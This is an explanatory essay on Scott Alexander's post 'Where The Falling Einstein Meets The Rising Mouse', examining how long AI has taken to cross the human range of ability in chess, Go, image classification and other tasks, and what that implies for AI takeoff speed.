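# Scott Alexander's "Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse": how fast AI crosses the human range of ability

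## Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence and the claim Alexander tested

Scott Alexander's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* is a blog post about how quickly artificial intelligence (AI) passes through the range of human ability. Alexander, an American psychiatrist and essayist, published it on his blog Slate Star Codex on 2 August 2017. He started from an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky held that the least intelligent human and Albert Einstein are almost equally intelligent when compared with minds of other kinds, so an AI that caught up with the least intelligent human would need very little further progress to overtake Einstein.

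Alexander had believed this. But Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, had collected records showing that chess and Go programs took decades to climb from mediocre human play to the best. The human range is the span of ability on a task from the weakest to the strongest human, and the crossing time is the number of years between the first AI at the bottom of that range and the first AI above its top. In the post, Alexander tries to explain why the crossing time in these games was long when Yudkowsky's picture suggests it should be short.

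### Three diagrams

The picture comes from Yudkowsky's essay *My Childhood Role Model* (23 May 2008), which has three diagrams. Each is a horizontal line on which intelligence increases to the right.

The simplest scale runs from "Village Idiot" to "Einstein", Yudkowsky's names for the bottom and top of the human range of intelligence. He says people ordinarily use this scale because they deal socially only with other people, so they never meet a mind outside it.

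Yudkowsky's own scale marks a mouse, a chimp, the village idiot and Einstein close together near the left, and the line continues far past them. The researcher Carl Shulman had noticed that some academics who discuss transhumanism, the project of using technology to take people beyond present human limits, seem to have a different scale in mind, which Yudkowsky shows in a third diagram. That scale spaces the mouse, the chimp, the village idiot, the average human, the college professor, the "transhuman" and Einstein evenly, with Einstein furthest to the right.

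The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held roughly that view. At the Singularity Summit, a conference at Stanford University in May 2006, he looked at the diagram with the village idiot next to Einstein and told Yudkowsky it seemed wrong: "I think Einstein should be way off on the right." Yudkowsky, who counted Hofstadter among his childhood heroes, was speechless. He attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap. At the age of twelve he had read about Jupiter Brains, imaginary planet-sized computers, and he expected to find things like that at the right of the scale. He also admitted that arguing from science fiction is a fallacy. This is a weak reply to Hofstadter, because the size of an imaginary computer has no bearing on how far apart two humans are.

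Most of Yudkowsky's essay is about the empty stretch of the scale to the right of Einstein, and he advises against treating Einstein as the ceiling. Alexander looks at the crowded left end and asks how wide the human range is compared with the distance an AI must travel to reach it. Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky says about the space above Einstein and still expect AI to spend fifty years below Einstein's level.

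### The argument, step by step

The full argument that AI will race through the human range has four steps:

1. Human brains share one design.
2. So the village idiot and Einstein are close together, compared with the gap between either of them and a chimpanzee.
3. So turning an AI at the village idiot's level into one at Einstein's level takes little work.
4. So AI will cross the human range quickly.

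Yudkowsky says in the 2008 essay that Einstein and the village idiot share a brain design. Both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and he calls whatever genetic differences separate them "engine tweaks". A reader objected at the time that a mouse has those three parts too, so the list cannot by itself show that humans are close to each other and far from everything else.

Yudkowsky had given a better reason two years earlier, in a draft chapter on AI and global risk (Yudkowsky, 2006). He imagined an adaptation that needs ten genes to work. If half the population carries each gene, independently of the others, the share of individuals with all ten is (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024. Almost nobody has the working adaptation, so natural selection has almost nothing to favour. A gene that depends on another gene gives a reliable advantage only once that other gene is common. In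 a species that reproduces sexually, complicated machinery therefore ends up in every member or does not evolve at all. All robins have wings, for example, though some may have smoother feathers than others.

This is a good argument that no human has a mental organ that other humans lack. But brains can still vary in size, or in how well the same parts work, and the ten-gene calculation doesn't show whether this variation makes a small or an enormous difference to what a person can do.

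Yudkowsky also describes the range as narrow in the essay, calling the gap between his two humans "tiny, in the space of brain designs". Later retellings tend to omit the qualifier about brain designs. He had put the point more strongly in the draft chapter, describing the whole range as a small dot on the scale from amoeba to human. He compared the differences that intelligence tests detect between people to millimetre differences in height "among a species of giants".

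The essay doesn't discuss the work of building an AI. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence*, a page that reproduces Yudkowsky's diagrams, says such arguments "sometimes go further", to the conclusion that crossing the human range also takes little development effort, so progress near human level will seem very fast. This extension needs the extra assumption that it is easy to get from one design to a similar one. That is sometimes true, but a small change can also be very hard to find, and an AI developer may not be working with anything like a brain.

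The essay gives no dates or rates of progress either, but Yudkowsky himself made the claim about speed in the published version of his chapter, which also came out in 2008. Fox (2024) quotes the passage in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*. Yudkowsky imagines an "AI arrow" that creeps steadily up the scale, past mice and chimpanzees. People keep calling the AIs dumb because the AIs cannot speak fluently or write science papers. Then the arrow crosses from below the village idiot to above Einstein in "one month or some similarly short period".

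He wrote that this *might* happen, and he called the jump only *apparently* sharp. The arrow in his story never speeds up. Observers see a leap because their own scale stretches out the human part. The reasoning is a division: the crossing time equals the width of the human range divided by the pace of progress. If the pace is steady and took decades to cover the distance from mouse to chimp, a crossing of one month requires the human range to be hundreds of times narrower than that distance. Everything rests on the width, and so on the kind of scale that one measures it with. (In 2025 Yudkowsky conceded that he had underestimated how long this stretch would take.)

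### Effort and performance

In a 2008 comment under the essay, Anna Salamon, later a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, distinguished two scales for comparing minds. An effort scale places minds by how much design work it takes to build them, and a performance scale by what they can accomplish, such as the problems they solve or the technology they invent. She thought the gap between chimps and humans was obviously much larger than any gap between humans on the effort scale, since the genetic differences took so much longer to evolve. She found this less obvious on the performance scale, especially if one compares differences rather than ratios.

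Invented numbers can illustrate her last point. Suppose a chimp scores 1 for technological innovation, the village idiot 10 and Einstein 100. The two gaps are equal as ratios, since each score is ten times the one before. As differences, the gap from chimp to idiot is 9 and the gap from idiot to Einstein is 90. The scores therefore support Yudkowsky's critics if the gaps are measured as differences, but leave the matter open if they are measured as ratios, and his diagram has no units that would settle which to use.

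Running is a real case in which the two scales give different results. AI Impacts points out that runners have nearly identical bodies, yet the fastest cover 100 metres in about half the time that a mediocre runner needs, and a mile in about a quarter. The two runners would be at the same point on a scale that sorted animals by leg design, but far apart on a scale of speed.

Yudkowsky called Salamon's comment a fair point. He agreed that the two scales differ in concept and that his claim is less obvious for performance, but he doubted that they diverge as much as the commenters seemed to think. He wrote that a sufficiently biased measure can make the gap as large as one likes. For example, counting how many times each mind has invented general relativity puts Einstein alone at the top. He wanted to know whether any scale that was natural from a non-human point of view, such as a chimpanzee's,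 would set Einstein so far apart.

He added that he meant whatever in a mind generates accomplishments, not the accomplishments themselves. If two copies of Einstein had the same education up to the age of 23, and one was then locked in an asylum while the other did physics and wrote letters, people would remember only one as a genius, although the two minds were the same.

It is reasonable to want to measure the generator, but this makes the diagram much harder to test, because nobody can observe the generator directly. Chess ratings, examinations and scientific papers all reflect performance, as does nearly everything people care about when they ask when AI will overtake them. If the diagram describes only the generator, a program that takes forty years to get from beginner to champion does not contradict it, but the diagram also can't be used to predict that the next program will be quicker.

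### Alexander's version

When Alexander restated the argument in 2017, he dropped the restriction to brain designs. He wrote that, in any objective terms, the gap between mice and chimps is immense and the gap between an average Joe and Einstein is trivial. His examples of such terms were the amount of evolutionary work, the number of neurons, measurable differences in brain structure, and "performance on various tasks". Because the last example belongs to the performance scale, his claim is bolder than the one in the 2008 essay, and game records can count as evidence against it.

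A forecaster who pictures the scale as evenly spaced might expect AI to match a mouse in 2020, a chimp in 2030, Joe in 2040 and Einstein in 2050. Alexander replied that if AI did match the mouse in 2020 and the chimp in 2030, then for all anyone knows it could match Joe on 1 January 2040 and Einstein on 2 January. He was claiming only that this can't be ruled out, and he chose the single day for effect. Because Joe is an average person, the example covers only the upper part of the human range.

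Alexander wrote that he had found the argument "really convincing" when he first heard it, and had thought that the history of Go supported it. He had used that history a year earlier in his *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for lay readers to the risks of AI far beyond human ability. In 1997 the best Go program, Handtalk, won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of eleven stones. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. In March 2016 AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander stressed the six months from no professional wins to victory over a world champion. But Go programs took nineteen years to get from struggling against a child to beating Lee, which is a much better estimate of how long they took to cross the human range.

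The Go story was meant to support a view about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. A takeoff is fast if it lasts days to months and slow if it lasts years or longer. Alexander also described a "moderate" takeoff in between, and dated it by adding fifty years to the history of Go. He showed how much depends on the scale by inventing two versions of an IQ that extends to animals. AI gains two points a year on both.

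| Mind | Score, first scale | AI gets there | Score, second scale | AI gets there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rat | 10 | 2020 | 30 | 2020 |
| Chimp | 30 | 2035 | 60 | 2035 |
| Village idiot | 60 | 2050 | 90 | 2050 |
| Average human | 100 | 2070 | 98 | 2054 |
| Einstein | 200 | 2120 | 100 | 2055 |

With the same minds and the same pace, the crossing takes seventy years on one scale and five on the other. (The first scale's chimp arrives five years late by Alexander's own rule, which delays every later date equally and leaves the seventy years intact.)

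Alexander preferred the second scale because of how much work each step took evolution. By his figures, getting from rat-like creatures to chimps took about fifty million years and major redesigns, getting from chimps to humans took about five million years and minor changes, and producing Einstein took no further evolution. His scores match these times only loosely. If fifty million years account for the thirty points between rat and chimp, five million should account for three, but he put the village idiot thirty points above the chimp. He offered the scores only as an illustration.

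The difference between seventy years and five matters because people could use the time to learn how to make AI safe. An AI of middling human ability would be capable enough to show how such systems go wrong, while some people could still outthink it. On the first scale, AI would take fifty years to go from average human ability to Einstein's. Alexander wrote in the *Superintelligence FAQ* that people could use those years to work with AIs as equals, "test and retest their programming", and build institutions for cooperation. On the second scale, AI would match Einstein one year after reaching average human ability, and after about six years it would be as far above him as he is above the village idiot. People would then have to do most of the work of making such systems safe before they had a human-level AI to study.

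## How long AI took to go from beginner to champion

Alexander began to doubt that AI would cross the human range quickly when he read the AI Impacts page on the range of human intelligence, which covers five tasks. Chess programs took roughly forty years to climb from an Elo rating of about 1,300 to 2,800. (Elo ratings measure playing strength from game results. A beginner has about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2,882.) Go programs took around 25 years to cover most of the distance from beginner to top professional. In checkers, a program could challenge a respectable amateur in 1952, and about forty years later, in 1994, the program Chinook beat the second-highest-rated player ever. In the fourth task, handling physical objects, robots had not yet crossed the human range and were still slow and clumsy.

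In the fifth task, the quiz show Jeopardy, AI took only two or three years to get from the level of the weaker champions to beating the best, which IBM's Watson did in 2011. But the weaker champions are already near the top of the human range. AI Impacts guessed that the full range is at least four times as wide, so crossing it would take a decade or more. AI Impacts based that guess on the slow crossings in the other games, so Jeopardy isn't further evidence that crossings are slow.

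The chess evidence was also weaker than it looked. AI Impacts took its chart from a 2002 article by L. Stephen Coles, who had apparently written it before 1993. Everything on the chart to the right of "now" was therefore a projection, though a roughly accurate one.

### The 2020 figures

In October 2020 AI Impacts published a separate page for each of several tasks, with a date for each end of the crossing.

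| Task | Start | End | Years | Part of the human range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 | Beginner to above the highest human rating |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | Over 30 | Beginner to above the best player |
| English draughts (checkers) | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 | Beginner to roughly level with the best player |
| StarCraft (a computer strategy game) | 1998 | 2018 | About 20 | Beginner to high professional |
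| ImageNet (classifying photographs) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Untrained person to trained person |

Chess has the best records. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who put a program at about 800 Elo in 1957 but gave no source. This was probably Alex Bernstein's program, the first that could play a complete game, so chess programs seem to have been at beginner level as soon as they could play at all. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2,902, a gain of 2,102 points in 49 years, or about 43 a year. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3,558. Programs had gained another 656 points in fourteen years, or about 47 a year, so their pace hardly changed as they passed the best humans.

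Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, assembled their own chess records for 1957 to 2019 and found a similar average gain of 37.6 points a year. They also explain why exponential growth in computing power produces such steady gains in strength. A chess program looks ahead through possible moves, and each further move multiplies the number of positions it must examine. If each player has ten possible moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 10,000 positions, and looking six ahead means examining 1,000,000. In their data, ten times the computing power is associated with 242 more Elo points, and differences in computing power account for 88% of the differences in strength.

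If that is right, the 49 years depended heavily on how fast computers improved, which has nothing to do with how far apart human brains are. The 88% probably overstates hardware's contribution, though, because programmers were improving their methods over the same decades and the two effects are hard to separate. Thompson and his co-authors mention a finding that a modern chess program could have played at Kasparov's level on a single ordinary computer from 1994, so computers could have crossed the human range sooner if people had known how to write the software.

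The start dates for the other games are less certain. Early Go programs had no ratings because they did not play in human tournaments. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) therefore relies on informed guesses from David Fotland, who wrote a successful Go program, and from a Go wiki. The first Go program dates from 1968, so AI could have taken anywhere from 30 to 49 years to go from beginner to champion.

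AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts from a television demonstration in 1956, takes most of its dates from Wikipedia and calls them somewhat unreliable. At the top of the human range, Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, before he withdrew because he had cancer, and it never beat him. Errors of five or ten years don't matter much here, because the question is whether AI took decades or months.

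In *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, Korzekwa (2020) based the start date on private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The end date is when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0 at the sequel, StarCraft II. That player ranked about thirteenth on that year's circuit, so AI had not yet crossed the full human range. The result also depends on whether the AI is allowed to give commands faster than human hands can.

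ImageNet, in which a program gets five guesses at what a photograph shows, is the example of a quick crossing. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) set the bottom of the human range at 81%, the median score of five casual testers. A program called AlexNet passed that in 2012 with 84.7%, though the best of the five testers had scored 89%. The paper set the top of the range using one person who had studied the categories and got 5.1% wrong. A program did slightly better than that in 2015. Nobody competes seriously at this task, so we don't know how well a gifted specialist could do. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, an independent project that took up AI Impacts' question, treats the same 5.1% as *average* human performance and dates superhuman performance to 2017.

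Diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage that doctors diagnose from images of the back of the eye, gives the opposite result. According to Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, a program in 1996 caught 88.4% of diseased eyes and correctly cleared 83.5% of healthy ones. The averages for specialists were 82% and 95%. Google's program drew level with specialists in late 2016, at 97.5% and 93.4%. Johnson sums this up as about ten years, but the dates are twenty years apart. Since the 1996 program was already close to the specialists, AI spent those twenty years in a thin slice at the top of the human range. (The studies used different sets of images, so the comparison is rough.)

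### Where to start and stop counting

The measured time is much shorter if the count starts near the top of the human range. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the first professional to lose to a Go program was the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. The six months that Alexander stressed therefore cover only the step from Fan to Lee Sedol, a much stronger professional. Earlier programs had already played at amateur levels for decades, and those levels make up most of the human range.

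Chess progress can be divided into stages in the same way. AI Impacts quotes a rule of thumb that a beginner has a rating of 800, an average player 1,500 and a professional 2,200. At 43 points a year, a program takes about sixteen years for each of those steps and another sixteen to get from 2,200 to 2,902. Even the range Alexander wrote about, from an average Joe to Einstein, therefore corresponds to about 33 years in chess.

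The length of the climb also depends on which achievement marks its end. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which gives 40 years for chess. AI Impacts prefers an end date of 2006 because winning one match does not prove a higher rating. In limit hold'em, a form of poker, *AI Performance on Human Tasks* counts 18 years from a better-than-average program in 1997 to an unbeatable one in 2015. Ending the count in 2007, when a program beat a team of six professionals, would give 10 years.

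AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, seems to have crossed the human range in hours. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program was given only the rules of each game and learned by playing against itself, starting from random moves. It took four hours to overtake Stockfish, a chess program already far stronger than any human, and eight hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee at Go.

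This result is the most favourable to Yudkowsky in the records, but the four hours are only the time one finished design took to learn. People had worked on computer chess for sixty years before they arrived at that design. DeepMind also used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games, so four hours was more than two years' work for a single chip. Still, the same method worked for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without retuning for each game, which suggests that once somebody has a general method of learning, the next task may not take decades.

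### How big a jump AlphaGo was

In September 2021 Yudkowsky argued about AlphaGo with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expects AI to improve fairly smoothly. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was exaggerating the jump. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, where a stone is the gap in strength that one extra stone at the start makes up for. By 2012 the best programs were strong amateurs. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, and one of those stones came from running on more hardware. By this count AlphaGo was close to the old trend, and the best humans were only another stone or two ahead.

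Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had picked stones as the graph's unit in hindsight because they made it look smooth. He thought that going from strong amateur to the highest professional rank in four years was an enormous leap. Christiano answered that by a stone he meant a fixed number of Elo points, and that the graph was older than AlphaGo. Yudkowsky accepted the point about stones.

Christiano at first conceded that Go programs had jumped five or six years ahead of schedule, but his estimate grew when he calculated the jump in Elo. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind rated its best self-taught Go program of 2017 about 3,200 points above the best of 2012. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken sixteen years instead of five, which put Go eleven years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and for ratings inflated by self-play, he settled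 on about ten. Alexander later sided with Yudkowsky on this point in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, calling AlphaGo a "discontinuous improvement" on earlier Go programs, though he granted Christiano that chess programs had improved gradually.

Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to the truth about the size of the jump, but the jump shortened Go's crossing time by at most ten years. Even if the whole gain had come below the level of the best human, Go would have taken forty-odd years without it instead of thirty-odd. Christiano attributed the jump to DeepMind putting a large team on Go when hardly anyone had invested in it before. This fits an estimate by Thompson and colleagues that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue had used against Kasparov.

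### The tasks that never get a graph

All these records could also mislead because of how the contests were chosen. In the comments under *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander asked why a computer searching millions of moves and a human with good intuitions so often play about equally well. A commenter called alexsloat replied that people compare humans with computers only where both have a chance of winning, and not in one-sided tasks such as compiling spreadsheets or political glad-handing.

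Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, pointed out that "computer" was once a job title for people who did arithmetic. Machines overtook them so quickly that nobody drew a graph. AI Impacts had not looked into arithmetic either. Sotala wanted a representative sample of all tasks, but thought it would be hard to get because nobody has a good definition of a task. (He also mentioned checkers as a game that computers had won without much notice, which is an awkward example, since the crossing took nearly four decades.)

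The commenter Eponymous accepted that this explains why the contests are close, but said Alexander's puzzle was why AI takes so long to get from the bottom of the human range to the top. Alexsloat agreed.

The reply holds for any single task. Chess programs took 49 years to cross the human range regardless of why people became interested in chess, and anyone who says AI must cross it quickly has to account for that. The reply is weaker for the list as a whole. As another commenter, Luminous Pretense, noted, the wider a task's human range, the more likely AI is to be partway through it when people look. Suppose half of all tasks take forty years to cross and half take one year, and new crossings begin at a steady rate. On any given day, forty slow crossings will be under way for every quick one. Someone who studied only the crossings under way would conclude that about 98% of tasks are slow,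 rather than half.

The records show that AI sometimes crosses the human range slowly, but they can't establish that this is typical. Diagnosing diabetic retinopathy is only one task, but it is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond good contests, because researchers had medical reasons to work on it.

### From board games to general intelligence

Much of the gap between a chess beginner and a world champion comes from study rather than differences between their brains. A beginner rated 800 may gain a thousand points from ten years of study. AI Impacts thought general intelligence might behave differently because training may affect it less. The ImageNet result is consistent with this. People don't spend years practicing image classification, and AI crossed the human range there in three years. Board games therefore probably overstate how long AI would need to cross the range that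 comes from differences between brains, which is the range Yudkowsky was talking about.

Games also don't test one reason people give for expecting a fast takeoff, which is that an AI as capable as a good AI researcher could help build its successor. A chess program that reaches grandmaster level doesn't help anyone write the next one. AI Impacts acknowledged that past crossing times would be a weaker guide to the future if AI could help improve itself. Chess does show that reaching human level need not speed up progress by itself.

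## Alexander's explanations for the slow crossing

Alexander considers four explanations in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*. He objects to three and leans tentatively towards the fourth, that the human range really is enormous.

### Mutational load

Everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations, known as their mutational load. If people differ in intelligence largely because some carry more of these mutations than others, the cleverest people have the same brain design as everyone else, only less damaged.

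Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, illustrates this with a yard full of rocket cars. The cars look alike, but some reach a few hundred miles an hour and others barely crawl. A mechanic can fix a rocket car with a broken fuel tank in an afternoon because nearly all the design work is already in it, but getting from the earliest cars to a rocket car took about two centuries. Someone who saw the yard while building a first car might wrongly conclude that once their car manages two miles an hour, it will soon be as fast as the best of them.

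Grace also points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one. AI passed the level of a dead human years ago, but that didn't mean it was about to pass living ones. A reader objected that dead brains lack electrical activity, which is what matters most. Grace answered that this was her point, because brains can have similar structures and still differ in ways that matter.

The argument from mutations works like a bath with the tap running and the plug out. Suppose each generation adds one new harmful mutation per person, and natural selection removes 1% of the existing stock. The stock settles at 100 per person, because 1% of 100 is one. How hard it would be to design a better brain doesn't enter into the calculation. We should therefore expect people to differ in intelligence whether improving on the human brain is easy or nearly impossible, and the differences can't tell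 us which it is. (Grace allows one exception: the differences would be informative if the harm from a typical mutation tracked the difficulty of designing a slightly better brain.)

Selection keeps seriously harmful mutations rare, so if mutational load matters, rare genetic variants should account for a good part of the differences between people. In *Genomic analysis of family data reveals additional genetic effects on intelligence* (2018), Hill, Arslan and colleagues studied about 20,000 Scots, many of them related. Variants that standard genetic tests pick up poorly, including rare ones, explained over half of the genetic variation in intelligence.

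Studies that count rare variants directly have found less. *The total burden of rare, non-synonymous exome genetic variants* reports no link with cognitive ability among 1,596 people. Chen, Tian and colleagues (2023) found a link in *The impact of rare protein coding genetic variation on adult cognitive function*, using data on 454,787 people. Those who carried more of the rare, damaging variants had less schooling, slower reactions and lower reasoning scores. Damage to a single gene, KDM5B, was associated with reasoning scores about half a standard deviation lower, or eight IQ points. But only 79 of the roughly 159,000 people with reasoning scores had that damage.

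*Common and rare genetic variant associations with cognitive performance across development* (Malawsky, Koko and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that rare variants in protein-coding DNA explain just 1% of the variation in adult cognitive performance. In the paper's own data on British children, the link between the most damaging variants and IQ at age four was 3.9 times stronger near the bottom of the IQ range than near the top. By age sixteen, the difference was no longer detectable.

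Most rare variants lie outside protein-coding DNA, so the 1% is too low for rare variants as a whole. *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes* (Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the whole genomes of 347,630 people. Averaged over 34 traits, rare variants accounted for 20% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and common variants for 68%. The rare share was largest for education, at about 43% of the heritability found in the genomes. Alexander later discussed this study in *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, on his newer blog, Astral Codex Ten. He noted that the study's intelligence test was short and unreliable, and that correcting for this would raise the estimated heritability of IQ to about 55%. The correction shouldn't much change the balance between rare and common variants, because random error in the test lowers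 the estimates for both.

So rare damage probably isn't the main reason people differ in intelligence. I don't think Grace's conclusion needs it to be, though.

Common genetic variants with tiny effects also produce better and worse copies of one design, and we can't tell from a good copy how much work a better design would take.

Alexander usually likes explanations based on mutational load, but he thought this one didn't solve the main puzzle. Whatever makes people differ, the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks immeasurably greater than the gap between an average person and Einstein. He is right that Grace's argument doesn't show how wide the human range is. It removes one reason to expect a quick crossing but doesn't explain why a crossing would take forty years.

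### Purpose-built hardware

Mice can't play chess, so it isn't clear what mouse-level chess would be. Alexander wondered whether the worst human players are already about as bad as anyone can be. If so, a program enters the human range almost as soon as it can play at all, and nearly the whole history of computer chess falls inside that range. This fits the record, since the first complete chess program already played at about beginner level.

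Alexander argues that beginners play badly, despite having human brains, because very little of the brain is working on the problem. People can catch balls, which takes fast and complicated calculation, yet most can't multiply two two-digit numbers in their heads. As an analogy, he imagines a girl with a $5,000 gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft, a game about building things from blocks. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of Minecraft blocks. It does only a couple of operations a second, no matter how fast the computer is.

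Brains that evolved for swinging through trees may play chess in the same roundabout way. On this view, a mouse has nothing to build the calculator with, a bad player has a slow one, and a master has found a way to use much more of the brain. Alexander mentions chess masters who say they simply see patterns on the board, and children who easily multiply ten-digit numbers.

Research on chess players supports the part about seeing. In an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, grandmasters and weaker experts talked through their search for the best move. According to *Cortical thickness and functional connectivity changes in Chinese chess experts*, both groups looked about 3.5 moves ahead on average, but the grandmasters went straight to the promising lines while the others spent time on dead ends. The sample was small and included no beginners. In *It Takes Two*, an eye-tracking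 study, novices more often than experts had to look directly at the pieces to identify them.

The research fits less well with the idea of a locked computer. Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews work on expertise and concludes that experts build mental representations through practice with good feedback. Experts recognise the situation, while novices reason step by step and often do badly because they don't know what is relevant. So a chess master has spent years building an ability, rather than unlocking one that was there all along. Expertise also doesn't seem to depend on a single region of the brain. Harel, Kravitz and Baker (2013), in *Beyond perceptual expertise*, found that expert recognition of objects draws on areas across the whole cortex, and that studies disagree about whether it uses the area that responds most to faces.

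Alexander raised self-driving cars as an objection. Driving requires recognising objects and steering around them, which brains evolved to do, so the human range should be narrow and AI should cross it quickly. His impression in 2017 was that the cars had stalled within that range, with fewer preventable accidents than a drunk or an untrained teenager would have, but more than a competent adult would.

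The stall has since ended, and Waymo now runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its published comparisons show that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers. Those comparisons average over all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, so they don't establish that the cars are safer than the best humans. The objection still holds, though, because self-driving cars spent years between the skill of bad drivers and that of good ones.

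Other visual tasks give mixed results. AI took three years to cross the human range in classifying photographs, as the hardware explanation predicts, but spent twenty years near specialist level in diagnosing eye disease. The explanation probably accounts for much of the width of the human range in chess and Go, where beginners start from almost nothing, but it doesn't account for slow crossings in general.

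### Uneven abilities

Perhaps AI only appears to spend decades at human level, because abilities much better and much worse than ours average out to something a human might score. Alexander thought self-driving cars were already much better than people at judging distances, reacting quickly and not getting lost, but much worse at coping with ice or animals on the road. Chess programs were similarly uneven for a while. Long after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, people could still exploit their weaknesses, and a human and a computer playing as a team could beat either one alone.

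This could turn several quick crossings into one slow one. Suppose a task has ten parts, and AI starts just below the human range on all of them. Progress begins on a new part every three years, and AI then crosses the human range on that part in one year. Its average performance across the parts takes 28 years to cross the range. If performance depends on the weakest part instead, AI stays below the human range for 27 years and then crosses it in one. Unevenness therefore slows the crossing only where strengths make up for weaknesses. In chess they often do, because deep search compensates for poor judgement. They do so less in driving, where quick reflexes are less help if the car's software has misinterpreted what is ahead.

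Alexander accepted that abilities are uneven but still found it surprising that the average falls inside the human range so often. It happens partly because, as one of his commenters noted, people mostly hold contests where both sides have a chance.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) raise the more basic problem that there may be no such average. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are vast numbers of possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system a score of 3.56, and an equally reasonable formula might give it a very different score.

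For example, suppose a typical human scores 100 on both reflexes and unusual situations, while an AI scores 300 on reflexes and 20 on unusual situations. If the two count equally, the AI averages 160, well above the human. If reflexes count for only a tenth of the total, the AI averages 48, well below the human.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", far better than people at some things and prone to errors that hardly any person would make. They argue that a ridiculous mistake, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as optical illusions don't prove that humans lack it. A high IQ score doesn't prove that a system has it either. People's scores on different cognitive tests rise and fall together, and Hill and colleagues estimate that the shared part makes up around 40% of the variation,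 but this pattern might not hold for machines.

This is a strong objection to placing mice, people and AI on one line, and it applies to Alexander's diagrams as much as to Yudkowsky's. It does much less to explain the game records. An Elo rating comes from wins and losses, so the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range don't depend on how anyone weighs tactics against strategy.

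### A very wide human range

Alexander's last explanation is that Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong. Humans may be so far beyond other animals that someone can fall a long way short of Einstein and still be far above a chimp. Mutational load then spreads people out across that range. He illustrates this with a made-up "Zoological IQ" on which a mouse scores 10, a chimp 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200.

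| Gap | Points | Years at 4 points a year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse to chimp | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Chimp to village idiot | 30 | 7.5 | 1.3 |
| Village idiot to Einstein | 150 | 37.5 | 2.0 |

An AI that starts from zero and gains four points a year matches the chimp after five years, then needs another 45 to match Einstein. It spends 37.5 of those years in the human range, which is close to the crossing times in board games. If AI instead doubles its score at regular intervals, the human range takes up only 2 of the 4.3 doublings from mouse to Einstein. That is still nearly half of them, and a much wider range than Yudkowsky drew. But Alexander chose the scores to make the idea work, so they are not evidence for it.

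Alexander looked for evidence in the encephalization quotient (EQ), which compares the size of an animal's brain with the size expected for its body. He gave mice an EQ of 0.5, chimps 2.5 and humans 7.5. The step from mouse to chimp is larger as a ratio (a factor of five against three), but the step from chimp to human is larger as a difference (5 points against 2). Alexander didn't know which comparison to use. Neither can show how much humans differ from each other, because both use a single figure for all humans.

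Variation in brain size among humans is more relevant. Alexander reports that brains ranged from 1,050 to 1,500 cubic centimetres in a sample of 46 European-American men, while chimps have 275 to 500. He calls the gap between the largest and smallest human brains "about the same" as the gap between the smallest human brain and a chimp's. By his figures, the first gap is 450 cubic centimetres and the second is 550 to 775, so the first is 58% to 82% as large. The comparison is much less favourable to him in ratios, since the largest human brain is 1.4 times the size of the smallest, which is 2.1 to 3.8 times the size of a chimp's.

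Alexander called this a very weak estimate and suggested that it understates the differences in intelligence, because most harmful mutations would make a brain less efficient without shrinking it. That is plausible, but the man with the largest brain in a sample isn't necessarily the most intelligent, so the comparison doesn't measure the gap between Einstein and the village idiot.

Measures of what people achieve suggest a wide range of ability. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. Most of these people were presumably above average in their field. But training and motivation also affect such results, and AI Impacts doesn't know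 how common such large differences are.
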